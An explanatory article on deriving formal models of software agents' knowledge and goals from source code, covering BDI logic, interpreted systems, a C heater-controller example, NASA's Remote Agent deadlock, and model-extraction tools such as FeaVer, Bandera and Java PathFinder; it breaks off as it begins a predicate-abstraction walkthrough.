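# Extracting formal models of an agent's knowledge and goals from program source code

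## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Formal verification uses mathematics to establish whether a program does what its designers require. In model checking, one of its most successful methods, a computer automatically and exhaustively checks a formal model of the program against a requirement. Most such requirements concern behaviour, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open or that every request eventually gets a reply.

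Researchers who work on software agents, programs that act on their own in a changing environment, also wanted to state requirements in terms of what an agent knows or believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to doing. They have developed logics that give such descriptions an exact meaning. In the late 1990s Michael Wooldridge, a British computer scientist, drew attention to a gap between these logics and real software. An agent written in Pascal, C or Java consists of variables and instructions, and none of these has to be labelled "belief" or "desire", so it is unclear where a model of the agent's beliefs and desires should come from.

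A heater controller of about ten lines of C is enough to show the difficulty.

```c
int main(void) {
    int r = 0, low = 0;
    while (1) {
        wait_for_next_cycle();  /* t can change here, and only here */
        r = read_sensor();      /* yields t - 1, t or t + 1 */
        low = (r < 18);
        if (low) heater_on();
        else heater_off();
        r = 0;                  /* discards the reading */
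    }
}
```

The true temperature, t, is a property of the room, and the program has no variable for it. We assume t is a whole number of degrees from 5 to 30. The sensor can err by one degree in either direction. C represents "true" by 1 and "false" by 0, so the flag `low` becomes 1 after a reading of 17 or less and 0 after a reading of 18 or more.

### Transition systems and model checking

A state of the whole system lists every fact that matters at one moment. For the heater, these facts are the values of t, r and `low`, whether the heater is on, and the program counter, which marks the instruction the processor will carry out next. A transition system is a set of such states with arrows showing which state can follow which. Suppose t is 18 and the sensor reads one degree too low. One arrow leads to a state with r = 17, the next to a state with `low` = 1, the next to a state with the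 heater on, and the last returns r to 0 and leaves `low` at 1. Two other arrows leave the same starting state, for the readings 18 and 19, so the possible futures branch.

Temporal logic is a language for stating requirements on these futures. The version that matters most here is CTL (computation tree logic), whose operators combine a choice of paths with a choice of moments. AG means "on all paths, always", and EF means "on some path, eventually". If *done* marks the moment just after the heater command, the formula AG(*done* and t ≤ 16 → heater on) requires the heater to be on at every such moment when the room is at 16 degrees or below. The formula holds because even a reading one degree too high is at most 17, which still turns the heater on. If 16 is replaced with 17, the formula fails because at t = 17 the sensor can return 18, which leaves the heater off. A model checker finds that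 run automatically and can print it as a counterexample.

For this, the checker also needs an environment model, which describes everything outside the program. Somebody has to supply it because the C code contains no rule for how t changes. One such model lets t jump to any value in its range at the start of a cycle, while another lets it move by at most one degree. The choice between them will affect what the heater knows.

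People usually supply the rest of the model too. In the standard procedure, which *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) describes, an engineer encodes the system in a dedicated modelling language, and the checker works on that encoding. Size is the persistent obstacle, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Two 32-bit integers alone have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations of values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, although the heater reaches only a tiny fraction of them. Compact data structures and abstraction, which merges many states into few, have made it possible to check systems with 10²⁵ states and more.

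### Beliefs, desires and intentions as links between worlds

Model checking of this kind needs only one sort of arrow, the step in time, while logics of agency add others. The best-known family of these, BDI logic (for belief, desire and intention), comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that an intention is a partial plan an agent has committed to, and that it can't be replaced by any combination of beliefs and desires. Rao and Georgeff (1991) formalized this view in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*.

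A possible world in their system is a whole tree of moments, with a single past and a branching future. The branches stand for the courses of action still open. At each moment t in a world w (t is here a point in time, not a temperature), three accessibility relations lead from w to other worlds. The relation B leads to the worlds that the agent considers possible, G to those in which it has its goals, and I to those that it has committed itself to trying to bring about. The operators get their meaning from these links:

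- BEL(φ) is true at w and t if φ is true at t in every world that B links to w at t.
- GOAL(φ) is true at w and t if φ is true at t in every world that G links to w at t.
- INTEND(φ) is true at w and t if φ is true at t in every world that I links to w at t.

If an agent considers exactly two worlds possible, and p is true in both but q in only one, the agent believes p and does not believe q. The worlds it considers possible can differ from moment to moment, so its beliefs can change.

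Rao and Georgeff also restrict how the three relations fit together. They use "goals" to mean desires that the agent has chosen and that are consistent with one another. Each world the agent believes possible must contain a goal world, which is that world with some branches removed, and each goal world must in turn contain an intention world. An agent therefore cannot have a goal that it believes is out of reach. But there can be goal worlds that match no world the agent believes possible, so the logic can represent a patient who believes that a filling always causes pain and who intends the filling without intending the pain.

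The definitions make truth depend entirely on the links, and in a model built for the purpose, someone has to choose those links. *On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that can fetch a beer from the refrigerator or open the front door. The robot doesn't know whether there is beer or whether anyone is at the door, so the model has four worlds, all accessible at the start. Once the robot has come back without a beer, only the two worlds without beer remain accessible, and when the doorbell rings, only worlds with a visitor do. A small automaton encodes these rules. To represent the robot's desires, the model adds two more worlds and an invented proposition, "high reward", because fetching one beer straight after another is worth less to the robot. The people who designed the example chose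 these beliefs and desires themselves, without using a robot-control program.

### The missing first step

Wooldridge and Ciancarini stated the problem most clearly in a 2001 survey in *Agent-Oriented Software Engineering*. To verify a program by model checking, one first derives from it a model that encodes all its possible computations, then checks whether the specification is true in that model. For specifications in computation tree logic (CTL), the second step is efficient, taking time proportional to the size of the formula multiplied by the number of states.

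*A Model-Theoretic Approach to the Verification of Situated Reasoning Systems* (Rao and Georgeff, 1993) found that checking takes linear time for one BDI logic and polynomial time for another, and the survey concluded that the second step remains efficient even with three extra operators. But La Torre and Parlato point out that the polynomial algorithm requires worlds with only finitely many moments. That suits a decision tree but not a program meant to run without end, such as the heater's loop. For worlds that unroll from finite transition systems and can go on for ever, they prove the problem PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that every known method can take exponential time. Their own algorithm for the CTL version takes time exponential in the number of worlds, but only polynomial in the size of the formula and of the automata that define the links.

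There was no method for the first step. Wooldridge and Ciancarini ask, "Where does the logical model characterizing an agent actually come from?" They imagine having to derive the three accessibility relations from a Pascal program. They see no way to do it, because BDI logic has no clear relationship to the computational models programmers use to implement agents.

In temporal logic, by contrast, the arrows of the heater's transition system follow from the meaning of C. The statement `low = (r < 18)`, for example, fixes exactly which state comes next. Programs can derive these arrows, and predicate abstraction, which keeps only the truth values of a few chosen conditions, helps keep the system small. But no rule of C determines which worlds the heater desires. Its ten lines of code are compatible with the goal of keeping the room at 18 degrees or more, keeping it at 17 or more, or burning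 fuel whenever the sensor reading is low.

Wooldridge and Ciancarini remark that programmers produce goal-directed behaviour even in ordinary code, every time they write a procedure in Pascal, C or Java. The goal is the procedure's post-condition, the state of affairs that should hold when it finishes. They describe this as what the programmer intends the procedure to achieve, and that intention may appear in the documentation, in a comment or nowhere. The account also fits only procedures that finish, in an environment that doesn't change while they run, so it doesn't fit a controller, which has no final state by which to judge it.

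Replacing model checking with proof does not help either. In deductive verification, one derives axioms describing a program's behaviour from the program itself, then proves the specification from them. The survey reports one attempt to do this for agents, using a logic of time and belief and two experimental agent languages, AGENT0 and Concurrent MetateM. It succeeded largely because both languages have a simple semantics close to that of rule-based systems, and because each agent is a symbolic reasoner with an explicit representation of its surroundings for the belief operator to describe. C provides neither such a semantics nor such a representation.

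### Computational grounding

According to the survey, the semantics of BDI logic is "ungrounded" because nothing ties the accessibility relations to any concrete computation. As a result, a developer cannot move systematically from a specification in terms of beliefs and desires to a program, and an analyst who has the program cannot determine what its beliefs and desires are. *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (Wooldridge, 2000) requires a theory of agency to be computationally grounded, meaning that it can be interpreted in terms of some concrete computational model. Only then can its formulas count as expressing properties of real systems. A mental term such as "knows" or "wants" therefore needs a precise rule that defines it in terms of the states or runs of an actual program.

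Such a rule already existed for knowledge. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts two conceptions of machine knowledge. On the prevailing one, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence expressing that fact, or if that sentence follows from other encoded sentences by the rules of some logic. The heater stores no sentences, so on this view it knows nothing. Rosenschein's alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyses knowledge as a relation between a machine's state and its environment's state over time. If the machine can be in a certain state only when the door is open, then in that state it knows that the door is open, even if nothing inside it resembles a sentence about doors.

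Two programs by Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, which Wooldridge and Ciancarini describe, applied this idea. RULER took a specification of what an agent should know about its environment and compiled it into a finite-state machine. It could do this because the "possible worlds" in the specification were specifically interpreted as states of such a machine. GAPPS took a goal, along with rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and produced a kind of lookup table from situations to actions. Both programs went from specification to machine, whereas Wooldridge's Pascal example requires going in the opposite direction. GAPPS also illustrates why this is harder for goals, since its table gives an action for each situation without any reasoning by the agent and need not state the goal that the table was produced from.

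### Knowledge as sameness of local state

Interpreted systems, a framework that Ronald Fagin and his co-authors made popular in the 1990s, express the same conception of knowledge in a form that a model checker can use. In the version of Lomuscio and colleagues, a system consists of several agents, one of which is the environment. Each agent has a set of local states, a set of actions, a protocol that lists the actions it can take in each local state, and a rule for how its local state changes when all the agents act. A global state is a combination of local states, one for each agent. For the heater, the environment's local state contains t, and the controller's contains r, `low` and perhaps the program counter.

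Write lᵢ(s) for the local state of agent i in the global state s. The definition of knowledge is then:

Kᵢφ is true at s if and only if φ is true at every reachable global state s′ with lᵢ(s′) = lᵢ(s).

An agent knows whatever holds in every reachable state that it cannot tell apart from the present one. The formula has the same form as the clause for BEL above, but the links now follow from the set of reachable states, which the transition system provides, and from the division of each state into the part the agent can access and the rest. This answers Wooldridge's question for knowledge in principle, provided someone can extract the transition system and justify the division. The definition does not extend to desires or intentions, and it rules out false beliefs because the present state is always among those the agent must consider.

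Even under the situated reading, possible-worlds logics imply that an agent that knows some facts also knows every logical consequence of them. Wooldridge and Ciancarini rightly object that no real agent is a perfect reasoner with unlimited time. The objection has less force against the situated reading, because an outside observer attributes knowledge to the controller from how its states correlate with the room, without supposing that the controller has drawn any inferences.

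### What the heater knows

Suppose the program has just discarded r at the end of a cycle, and `low` is 1. The local state consists of r, `low` and the program counter. What the controller knows about t is whatever holds in every reachable global state with this local state. The flag is 1, so the last reading was 17 or less. The sensor errs by at most one degree, so t was at most 18 when the program took the reading, and t has not changed since. These states therefore have t = 5, 6 and so on up to 18. Since t ≤ 18 in all of them, the controller knows that t ≤ 18. It does not know that t ≤ 17, because in one of them the room is at 18 degrees and the sensor has just returned 17. The controller knows no more than this even if the room is actually at 12 degrees.

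If we delete the line `r = 0` and the reading was 15, the local state contains r = 15. The only reachable states that match it have t equal to 14, 15 or 16, so the controller knows that t lies between 14 and 16. Its heating behaviour is unchanged, because the next reading overwrites r before the program uses it again. Two programs can therefore switch the heater on and off identically but differ in what they know, so a model that records only the switching cannot determine what a program knows.

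The original program had the number 15 in its memory a moment earlier, but this makes no difference under the definition above, because only the present local state counts. Lomuscio and colleagues call such a semantics observational and note that local states need not record earlier ones. The alternative, perfect recall, lets knowledge depend on the agent's whole history of local states. Under perfect recall, the controller would still know at the end of the cycle that t lies between 14 and 16, although no variable holds that information any longer. The observational reading is more natural for source code analysis, because the program's knowledge then depends only on what its memory still contains.

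What the controller knows also depends on whether its local state includes the program counter. Suppose the local state consists of the variables alone. The values r = 0 and `low` = 1 occur at the end of a cycle and again just after the call to `wait_for_next_cycle()`, when the temperature may have changed but `low` still reflects the old reading. These two moments have the same local state, so the controller no longer knows that t ≤ 18, even at the end of the cycle. How much it still knows depends on the environment model. If t moves by at most one degree per cycle, the controller knows that t ≤ 19; if t can jump, it knows only that t is within the range that always holds.

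| At the end of a cycle with `low` = 1 | Program counter in the local state | Variables only, t moves by at most one degree | Variables only, t can jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program discards r | t ≤ 18 | t ≤ 19 | nothing beyond 5 to 30 |
| Program keeps r = 15 | 14 ≤ t ≤ 16 | 13 ≤ t ≤ 17 | nothing beyond 5 to 30 |

There are reasons both to include the program counter in the controller's local state and to leave it out. No expression in the C program can read the counter, which suggests leaving it out. But the controller's next action depends on it, since with identical variables the program waits at one point and reads the sensor at another. In an interpreted system, an agent's protocol selects actions by its local state alone. A controller without the counter therefore could not execute its instructions in order, unless the modeller gave the counter to the environment and let the environment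 issue the instructions one by one. This favours including the counter. The C code does not settle the matter, so whoever extracts a model from it has to decide before any formula about knowledge has a truth value.

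## NASA's Remote Agent: a model built by hand from an agent's code

In 1997 a NASA team set out to model-check part of the Remote Agent, a program designed to control a spacecraft without step-by-step commands from the ground. The team had no tool that could turn the agent's source code into a model, so it read the code and wrote the model by hand. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes this work. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues) covers both this work and a second analysis, which followed a deadlock in space.

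### The lock table and the daemon

NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) developed the Remote Agent, which flew on the experimental probe Deep Space 1. Its planner turned mission goals into sequences of tasks, and its Executive carried out those tasks by commanding the spacecraft's systems. A third component, Livingstone, monitored the spacecraft, diagnosed failures and suggested recovery actions to the Executive. The programmers wrote the Executive in a multi-threaded version of Lisp, in which many tasks can be under way at once.

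The 1997 analysis covered part of the Executive's bottom layer, which works like an operating system for these tasks. A task often needs some property of the spacecraft to hold while it runs, for example that a camera is on, and another task may need the camera off. To prevent such conflicts, a task must lock a property in a shared table before trying to achieve it. A flag in the table records whether the task has succeeded. A separate database lists the properties that currently hold. If a locked property stops holding after a task has achieved it, the property counts as broken, and the tasks that depend on it must stop. A background process, the daemon, looks for such mismatches between the table and the database. It sleeps until either one changes.

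The lock table records what each task is trying to achieve, and the database records what the software takes to be true. The Executive therefore comes closer to having explicit goals and beliefs than the heater controller does. The modellers, however, treated both structures as ordinary data and stated requirements only on the software's behaviour.

### From 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela

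The team's model checker, Spin, reads models in Promela, a language for processes that share variables and send each other messages. Spin explores the orders in which the steps of these processes can interleave. To save work, it skips orders that differ from others only in ways that cannot matter. Users can write requirements as assertions at particular points in the model or as formulas in LTL (linear temporal logic), which describes single runs, whereas CTL describes branching futures. To check an LTL formula, Spin builds an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula, then searches the model for such a run.

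The modellers kept the important operations on the lock table and dropped most other details, which reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela. They also limited the number of tasks and properties. The daemon's structure changed little. The Promela version uses one operation to test for inconsistencies and run the recovery routine, which are separate steps in the Lisp code. The Lisp code also calls a function to check whether any new event has occurred since the last test. The Promela version makes this check explicit by storing the old sum of two event counters in a one-byte variable and comparing it with the new sum.

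Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, spread over six calendar weeks, and verification took about one more week. A typical run of Spin took only 0.5 to 20 seconds, exploring between 3,000 and 200,000 states and using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory. The human labour was part abstraction and part translation from Lisp to Promela. The translation was slow because Lisp can express much more than Promela.

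The modellers chose their abstractions before anyone had stated the requirements, so they could not tailor the model to those requirements. They did not prove that the model preserved the program's errors, and Havelund and colleagues acknowledge that it may have left some out. A successful check of the model would therefore have given no guarantee about the program. But every error the modellers found in the model was also an error in the Lisp code.

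### What Spin found

The first requirement was that a task releases all its locks before it terminates. The modellers expressed this as an assertion at the end of each task. The second, written in linear temporal logic (LTL), was that whenever a property breaks, all the tasks relying on it eventually terminate, either by themselves or because the daemon aborts them.

The analysis uncovered five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made the program execute some code twice. (The paper's abstract describes all five as concurrency errors, but its detailed account describes only four that way.) The Remote Agent's programmers said that other methods would probably have missed the errors.

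The first requirement was violated when a property broke just as a task was about to release its lock on that property. The daemon could then interrupt the task, which would terminate with the lock still in the table. The programmers had foreseen such interruptions and protected all the code except the lock release.

Another error was in the daemon. Its event counters are meant to catch events that occur while it is checking the table, but they left a small gap in which it could miss an event. Suppose the stored sum of the counters is 7.

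1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no inconsistency.
2. It compares the counters with the stored sum. They still add up to 7, so there has been no new event, and the next instruction is to wait for one.
3. Before the daemon executes that instruction, a property breaks. A signal announces the change and raises the sum to 8. Signals wake only processes that are already waiting, and the daemon is not yet waiting.
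4. The daemon executes the wait and goes to sleep.

The daemon could detect the missed event by comparing 7 with 8, but it makes this comparison only when it is awake. If no further event occurs, the affected tasks keep relying on a property that no longer holds. The modellers proposed putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another process.

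### The deadlock in flight

The team presented its analysis at the SPIN workshop in Paris on 2 November 1998, nine days after Deep Space 1 launched (*SPIN98 Workshop*, 1998). The Remote Agent took control of the probe on 17 May 1999. At 7:00 the next morning it became clear that the Executive had failed to carry out a command. It was blocked, although the spacecraft and the rest of the agent were healthy. The engineers collected what data they could and, as SpaceDaily reported at the time, halted the experiment from the ground at 4:10 that afternoon, with about 70 per cent of its objectives achieved. They found the cause the same day, and a six-hour run that Friday achieved the remaining objectives. They also wrote a patch, but mission managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

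Two concurrent tasks, here called A and B, had blocked each other. Task A waits for event 1 and then signals event 2, while B waits for event 2 and then signals event 1. Like the daemon, A first compares an event counter with its stored value and waits only if they are equal. The counter values below are invented for illustration.

| Step | What happens | Counter for event 1 | Value A remembers |
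|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tests for a new event 1 and finds none | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | B signals event 1, but A is not waiting yet, so the signal does not wake it | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | B finds no new event 2 and waits for one | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | A resumes after its test and waits for event 1 | 5 | 4 |

Tasks A and B can now be woken only by each other, so neither can ever run again. The daemon has the same gap between test and wait, but it recovers at the next event from any source. JPL had tested the system for more than 300 hours on its flight system testbed without hitting the timing that causes this deadlock.

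In a later talk, Pecheur, a member of the Ames group, says that verification had found the bug two years before. This slightly overstates the result, because the 1997 analysis found the same pattern elsewhere in the Executive, and the programmers wrote the lines that failed in flight only after that analysis had ended. The team was evaluating model checking and lacked the resources to cover the whole Executive. To catch the new error, somebody would have had to recognize the old pattern in the new code or model that code too, and few projects could repeat the modelling after every change at the 1997 rate.

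### A weekend with the source code

On the Friday after the deadlock, the verification group at Ames was given the Executive's source code and challenged to find the error. The group knew only that the fault involved communication between the planner and Executive processes. It gave itself until Monday, when the flight team would return. Some members picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines of code. On Saturday they passed these to their colleagues and explained the data structures, but didn't say which lines they suspected. By Sunday morning the second group had written an abstract model in Java. Java PathFinder, an early Java-to-Promela translator, converted the model for Spin, which reported the deadlock.

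The two groups were less separate than they sound, because members of both recognized the pattern from 1997. Havelund and colleagues say this recognition contributed greatly to narrowing the search. The weekend is good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a small piece of code. It is still unknown whether a model checker could have found the error if it had been applied to the whole Executive.

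The group still built the abstraction by hand, but it took only about two hours this time, mainly because the fragment was so small. They had to rewrite the relevant Lisp code in Java before they could use the translator. They also had to limit the event counter, which grows forever and so produces infinitely many states. In the Java model it counts 0, 1, 2 and returns to 0. Nobody proved that this change was harmless, and in general it is not. If exactly three events arrived between two tests, the counter would have the same value at both, and the model would wait where the real program continues.

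The same group built a tool that replaces such guesses with predicate abstraction. The user names the variables to remove, here the counters, and the conditions to keep, such as "the task's remembered count equals the event's count". The tool then rewrites each assignment to update the truth values of these conditions. Suppose the event's counter goes up by one. If the two counts were equal before, the condition becomes false. If they were unequal, the increase may have made them equal, so the abstract program allows both outcomes unless another condition rules this out. The tool uses an automatic checker of logical formulas to determine which case applies.

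The tool produces an over-approximation, which is an abstract model that includes every behaviour of the program and possibly others. If all runs of the abstract model satisfy a requirement, so do all runs of the Java program, but a counterexample may come from behaviour that the program doesn't have. The user has to choose good conditions, because poor ones make the model too coarse to prove anything. The guarantee applies only to the Java code, so people may have made mistakes when rewriting the Lisp fragment that the tool would not detect.

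### Why Livingstone was easier to translate

Livingstone consists of a general reasoning engine and a model of the particular spacecraft, which people write in a dedicated declarative language. In *From Livingstone to SMV*, Pecheur and Simmons (2000) describe a program that automatically translates these models into the language of SMV, a model checker for CTL. The program also translates the requirements, and it translates SMV's counterexamples back into Livingstone's terms. Pecheur and Simmons point out that Livingstone's developers therefore do not have to convert their designs by hand or learn the technical details of SMV. According to Pecheur (2006), SMV can exhaustively analyse systems with more than 10⁵⁰ states. The approach continued to be used after the Remote Agent. In *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*, Nelson and Pecheur describe a successor to the translator,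 JMPL2SMV, as part of their work on health monitoring for a planned shuttle.

Translation was easy, according to Pecheur, because the two languages are similar. A Livingstone model already describes a set of transition systems running side by side, and its variables take a few qualitative values instead of exact numbers. For example, a valve might be open, closed or stuck, and the flow through it zero or positive. A model that lists the valve's modes and the possible changes between them already gives the states and transitions, so the translator only has to change the notation. In a Lisp program the transitions are implicit, and a translator must find them by following function calls, loops and data structures that appear only at run time. Lisp integers can also be arbitrarily large.

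A person still has to choose the abstraction in a Livingstone model, such as deciding that "zero or positive" describes the flow in enough detail. Livingstone needed that decision for diagnosis anyway, so no one had to make it again for verification.

The translated model also describes something different: how the spacecraft's components behave and fail. This makes it something like the agent's beliefs about its own hardware. SMV can test whether the model has the properties its designers expect. It cannot find faults in the reasoning engine or in the Executive's Lisp code, where the deadlock occurred. For the reasoning engine, Pecheur recommends a theorem prover operated by an expert.

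### Decisions an automatic extractor would have to make

A program that extracts models from ordinary source code needs a general rule, or an instruction from its user, for each of the following.

1. Which code to include. An error that depends on an omitted part cannot appear in the model.
2. Which variables to keep, and which values to merge. The event counter alone received three treatments: a one-byte sum, a count that restarts after 2, and a set of true-or-false conditions.
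3. How many tasks, properties and other objects can exist at once. A model with two tasks cannot show an error that needs three.
4. Where one process can interrupt another. If the modellers had merged the daemon's test and wait into a single step, the error would have vanished from the model.
5. What calls to the underlying system do. The deadlock depends on the fact that a signal wakes only processes already waiting. If the model stored signals for later, A would wake at once.
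6. What the environment can do, and when. The daemon's code contains no rule for when a property breaks, and Spin found the error because the model let one break between the test and the wait.
7. What the words in a requirement mean in terms of the program's data. "Broken", for example, combines a lock, a flag and the absence of an entry in the database.
8. Whether the model may add behaviours, omit some, or both. The answer determines how far to trust a successful check and how far to trust a counterexample.
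9. What each process can access, if the requirements mention knowledge. The Remote Agent analyses never had to settle this. In the faulty run, the sleeping daemon has stored 7 while the shared counters add up to 8. If the counters belong to its local state, then by the definition of knowledge for interpreted systems it knows that an event has occurred since its last test, even though it is asleep. If they do not, it doesn't know this.

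## Finite-state models extracted from C and Java code

A handwritten model describes one version of a program, so it can become outdated when programmers change the code. Holzmann and Smith raise a second objection in *Software model checking* (2001), that verification with such a model can be no more reliable than the people who carry out its manual steps. If people make more mistakes on larger tasks, they make more in both the program and the model, so the method becomes less reliable as the application grows.

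By then several groups had built tools that derive the model from ordinary C or Java code. These tools build only the transition system and do not represent beliefs or desires, so they show how much of Wooldridge's first step a computer can carry out when every requirement concerns behaviour.

### A telephone switch rechecked every few days

In the late 1990s Lucent was developing a new telephone switch, the PathStar access server. Gerard Holzmann, who wrote the model checker Spin, worked at Lucent's research arm, Bell Labs. His paper *Logic Verification of ANSI-C code with SPIN* (2000) describes how his group checked the switch's call-processing software.

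All of this software was in a single module of C code, in which special markers identified the main control states. In August 1998 the group built a prototype that parsed the module and produced a Spin model. Spin then checked the model against a library of general requirements on call processing. The group repeated the extraction and checks every few days for 18 months to keep up with changes in the code.

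The extractor was part of FeaVer, a system that users operated through a web browser. Holzmann and Smith write in *Automating Software Feature Verification* (2000) that FeaVer kept a database of requirements with the latest result for each. FeaVer reported a violation either as a chart of the messages exchanged or as a trace through the C source, so an engineer could follow an error without reading the Spin model.

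Holzmann's paper reports that the method quickly caught concurrency faults with little work by the user, but it doesn't give the number of errors found. Concurrency faults depend on the order in which separate processes act. Ordinary tests of a distributed system often miss them because the same test can give different results each time.

In February 2000 the group removed the need for markers by building the extractor into a public parser for the full C language. The revision took about a month. The new tool, AX (short for Automaton eXtractor), later became known as Modex.

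### One rule for each statement

No program can decide for every C program whether it terminates or can deadlock. One response is to restrict the language, which Bell Labs tried from 1988 to 1993 with a verifier for part of SDL, a specification language for telephone systems. The restrictions were too strict for routine programming. AX accepts all of C and simplifies the model instead.

AX first parses the source and keeps each procedure's control flow (its statement order, branches and loops). It then looks up every declaration, assignment, function call and branch condition in a table that pairs each with a rule. The "keep" rule copies the statement into the model, "hide" drops it, and "print" and "comment" keep its text as a record but not its effect. For anything else, the user writes an explicit translation. Finally, AX simplifies the result, for instance by deleting a branch whose alternatives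 are both empty.

In a telephone switch, the C code starts a timer by setting an integer to 60 or 10, counts it down, and stops it by setting it to 0. If the requirements depend only on whether the timer is running, an explicit translation can replace the integer with one true-or-false variable. The assignments of 60 and 10 become "true", and the assignment of 0 becomes "false". After a countdown step, the timer may or may not have reached zero, so the model allows both values.

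AX also checks that the rules are consistent. If the user hides r in the heater program, AX requires the user to hide or translate `low` as well, because `low` gets its value from r. If both are hidden, AX replaces the test `if (low)` with a free choice, so the resulting model can switch the heater on at any temperature.

Each branch condition appears in the table twice, once as written and once negated. If the user maps both versions to "true", the model can take either branch, which adds behaviours and is safe for proving a requirement. If the user maps one version to "false", the model leaves out that branch, and a successful check covers only the remaining case. Depending on the mappings, the table can therefore produce an over-approximation, an under-approximation or a mixture.

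Holzmann's figures for five programs show where the approach saves work.

| Program | Entries in the table | Entries with explicit translations | Share of the model written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathStar call processing | 478 | 10% | 25% |
| Checkpoint management system | 198 | 21% | 31% |
| FeaVer's own client-server software | 104 | 66% | 50% |
| Alternating-bit protocol, 54 lines | 24 | 50% | 4% |
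| Quicksort, 59 lines | 16 | 75% | 73% |

Quicksort, a sorting procedure, was a deliberate test of the tool outside its intended domain, since the procedure's correctness depends on data and involves no concurrency. The telephone software is mostly control flow, which a parser can always recover. The table for the telephone software was also stable, so when the code changed, the user had to review only new or altered entries.

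When AX finds a statement with no obvious counterpart in Spin's language, such as an access through a pointer, it prints or hides the statement as a last resort. The model then runs immediately, but it may be wrong, because a hidden statement may have changed a variable that the model keeps. Holzmann accepts that for many fragments of C, nobody will be able to prove an abstraction sound. He defends such checks as exploratory, since they can find errors even though a pass does not guarantee that the program has none.

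### Slicing and data abstraction for Java

Bandera, a set of tools from Kansas State University, based more of the decisions on the requirement being checked. *Software Model Checking* (Dwyer, 2002) describes it as a compiler that outputs a model instead of an executable program. Bandera can produce models for several checkers, including Spin, and translates counterexamples back into Java, where the user can step through them forwards and backwards.

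Its first way to shrink a program is slicing, which removes code that cannot affect the requirement. According to Joehanes (2001), the slicer starts from the variables and program points that the requirement mentions, builds a graph of the dependences between statements, and keeps only the statements that can influence the starting points. Programs with several threads, which are strands of execution that run side by side, have extra dependences because one thread may change a variable that another reads, or may fail to send a signal that another is waiting for.

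Given a requirement on t and the heater, a slicer of this kind would keep the sensor reading, the flag and the test in the heater code. It would delete `r = 0`, which has no effect on the heating. But that line affects what the controller knows at the end of a cycle, so slicing can change the answer to a question about knowledge.

Bandera's second method, data abstraction, replaces a variable's values with a few classes. An integer might become "negative", "zero" or "positive". The sum of two positive numbers is then positive. The sum of a positive and a negative number could be any of the three, so the model has to allow for all of them. Kansas State University's *Tool-Support Program Abstraction* gives the example of a stack, where the model might keep the number of items but not the items themselves.

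The model designer assigns an abstraction to each variable, usually from a library. The choice depends on the requirement. For the heater's r, the three signs would be useless because every sensor reading is between 4 and 31, so always positive, and the program's behavior depends on whether r is below 18. The project's home page, Kansas State University's *About Bandera*, describes fully automatic extraction as the ultimate goal but assumes that an analyst may have to guide the tool.

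### Running the program in a special virtual machine

The first Java PathFinder, which NASA's group used on the weekend after the Remote Agent's deadlock, translated Java into Promela, Spin's language. Visser, Havelund and colleagues explain in *Model Checking Programs* why the group abandoned this design. Every Java feature needs a counterpart in Promela, but some, such as floating-point numbers, have none. The translator also needs source code, which is often missing for libraries.

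The second version of Java PathFinder (JPF) executes the program's bytecode instead of translating the program. Bytecode is the list of simple instructions that a Java compiler produces from source code for a Java virtual machine. JPF has its own virtual machine, which can also store the program's complete state and return to it later.

The Remote Agent's deadlock shows why this helps. Suppose task A has found no new event but has not yet begun to wait, so either A or B could act next. An ordinary virtual machine would pick one and continue. JPF stores the state, lets A act and explores what follows. Then it backtracks, restoring the stored state, and lets B act instead. On this path B sends its signal before A is waiting, and both tasks end up waiting forever.

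JPF obtains the transition system by executing the program's own instructions, so nobody has to write or trust a translation. Its main difficulty is the size of each state, which includes every thread with its stack of unfinished method calls, the variables of every class and all the objects in memory. To reduce this, the group stored each component once in a table and represented a state as a list of table positions. Most steps change only one or two components, so successive states share nearly all their entries. JPF also uses the tables to rebuild a state when it backtracks, and with them it could examine 6,000 to 10,000 states per second.

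JPF also has to recognize when two states differ only in irrelevant ways. A Java program that prints "0" in an endless loop creates a new text buffer on each pass, so its memory never looks the same twice. If JPF removes objects that the program can no longer reach before comparing states, the program soon returns to a state JPF has already seen, and the search ends after two printed zeros. JPF can also ignore some differences in the order of events. In a small program with two independent threads, it explored 258 states without any reductions, 105 when it ignored the order in which objects were created, 68 when it skipped equivalent orderings of the threads, and 38 when it did both.

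Patrice Godefroid's talk *Software Model Checking* (2005) divides the field into tools that extract an abstract model, such as FeaVer, Bandera and SLAM (explained in the next part), and tools that systematically explore runs of the program itself, such as JPF. An error that JPF finds by running a complete Java program is a real error. But a program with unbounded data can have infinitely many states, so the search may never finish. Visser and colleagues expected model checking alone to handle programs of about 10,000 lines. They gave up speed to make JPF easier for others to extend, and Spin was at least ten times faster.

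A later extension of JPF runs programs written in agent languages on the same virtual machine. In 2000, Holzmann was already planning to allow fragments of C inside Spin models, with their data included in the stored state. *Model Driven Code Checking*, by Holzmann, Joshi and Groce, later described a shift in research towards checking code directly, with high-level models in a different role.

### Predicate abstraction on the heater program

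A user of AX or Bandera has to judge which details matter. SLAM, a tool for C programs that Microsoft developed around 2000, finds many of them automatically. It starts with a very coarse model, searches it for an error and uses each false alarm to determine which details to add. This method is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR. Edmund Clarke and colleagues automated the same idea for hardware at about the same time.

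The heater program illustrates the whole procedure. The requirement is that t is at most 18 whenever the heater is on. We check it just after the heater command, because a heater that the program turned on at 18 degrees is still on if the temperature jumps to 25 at the start of the next cycle.

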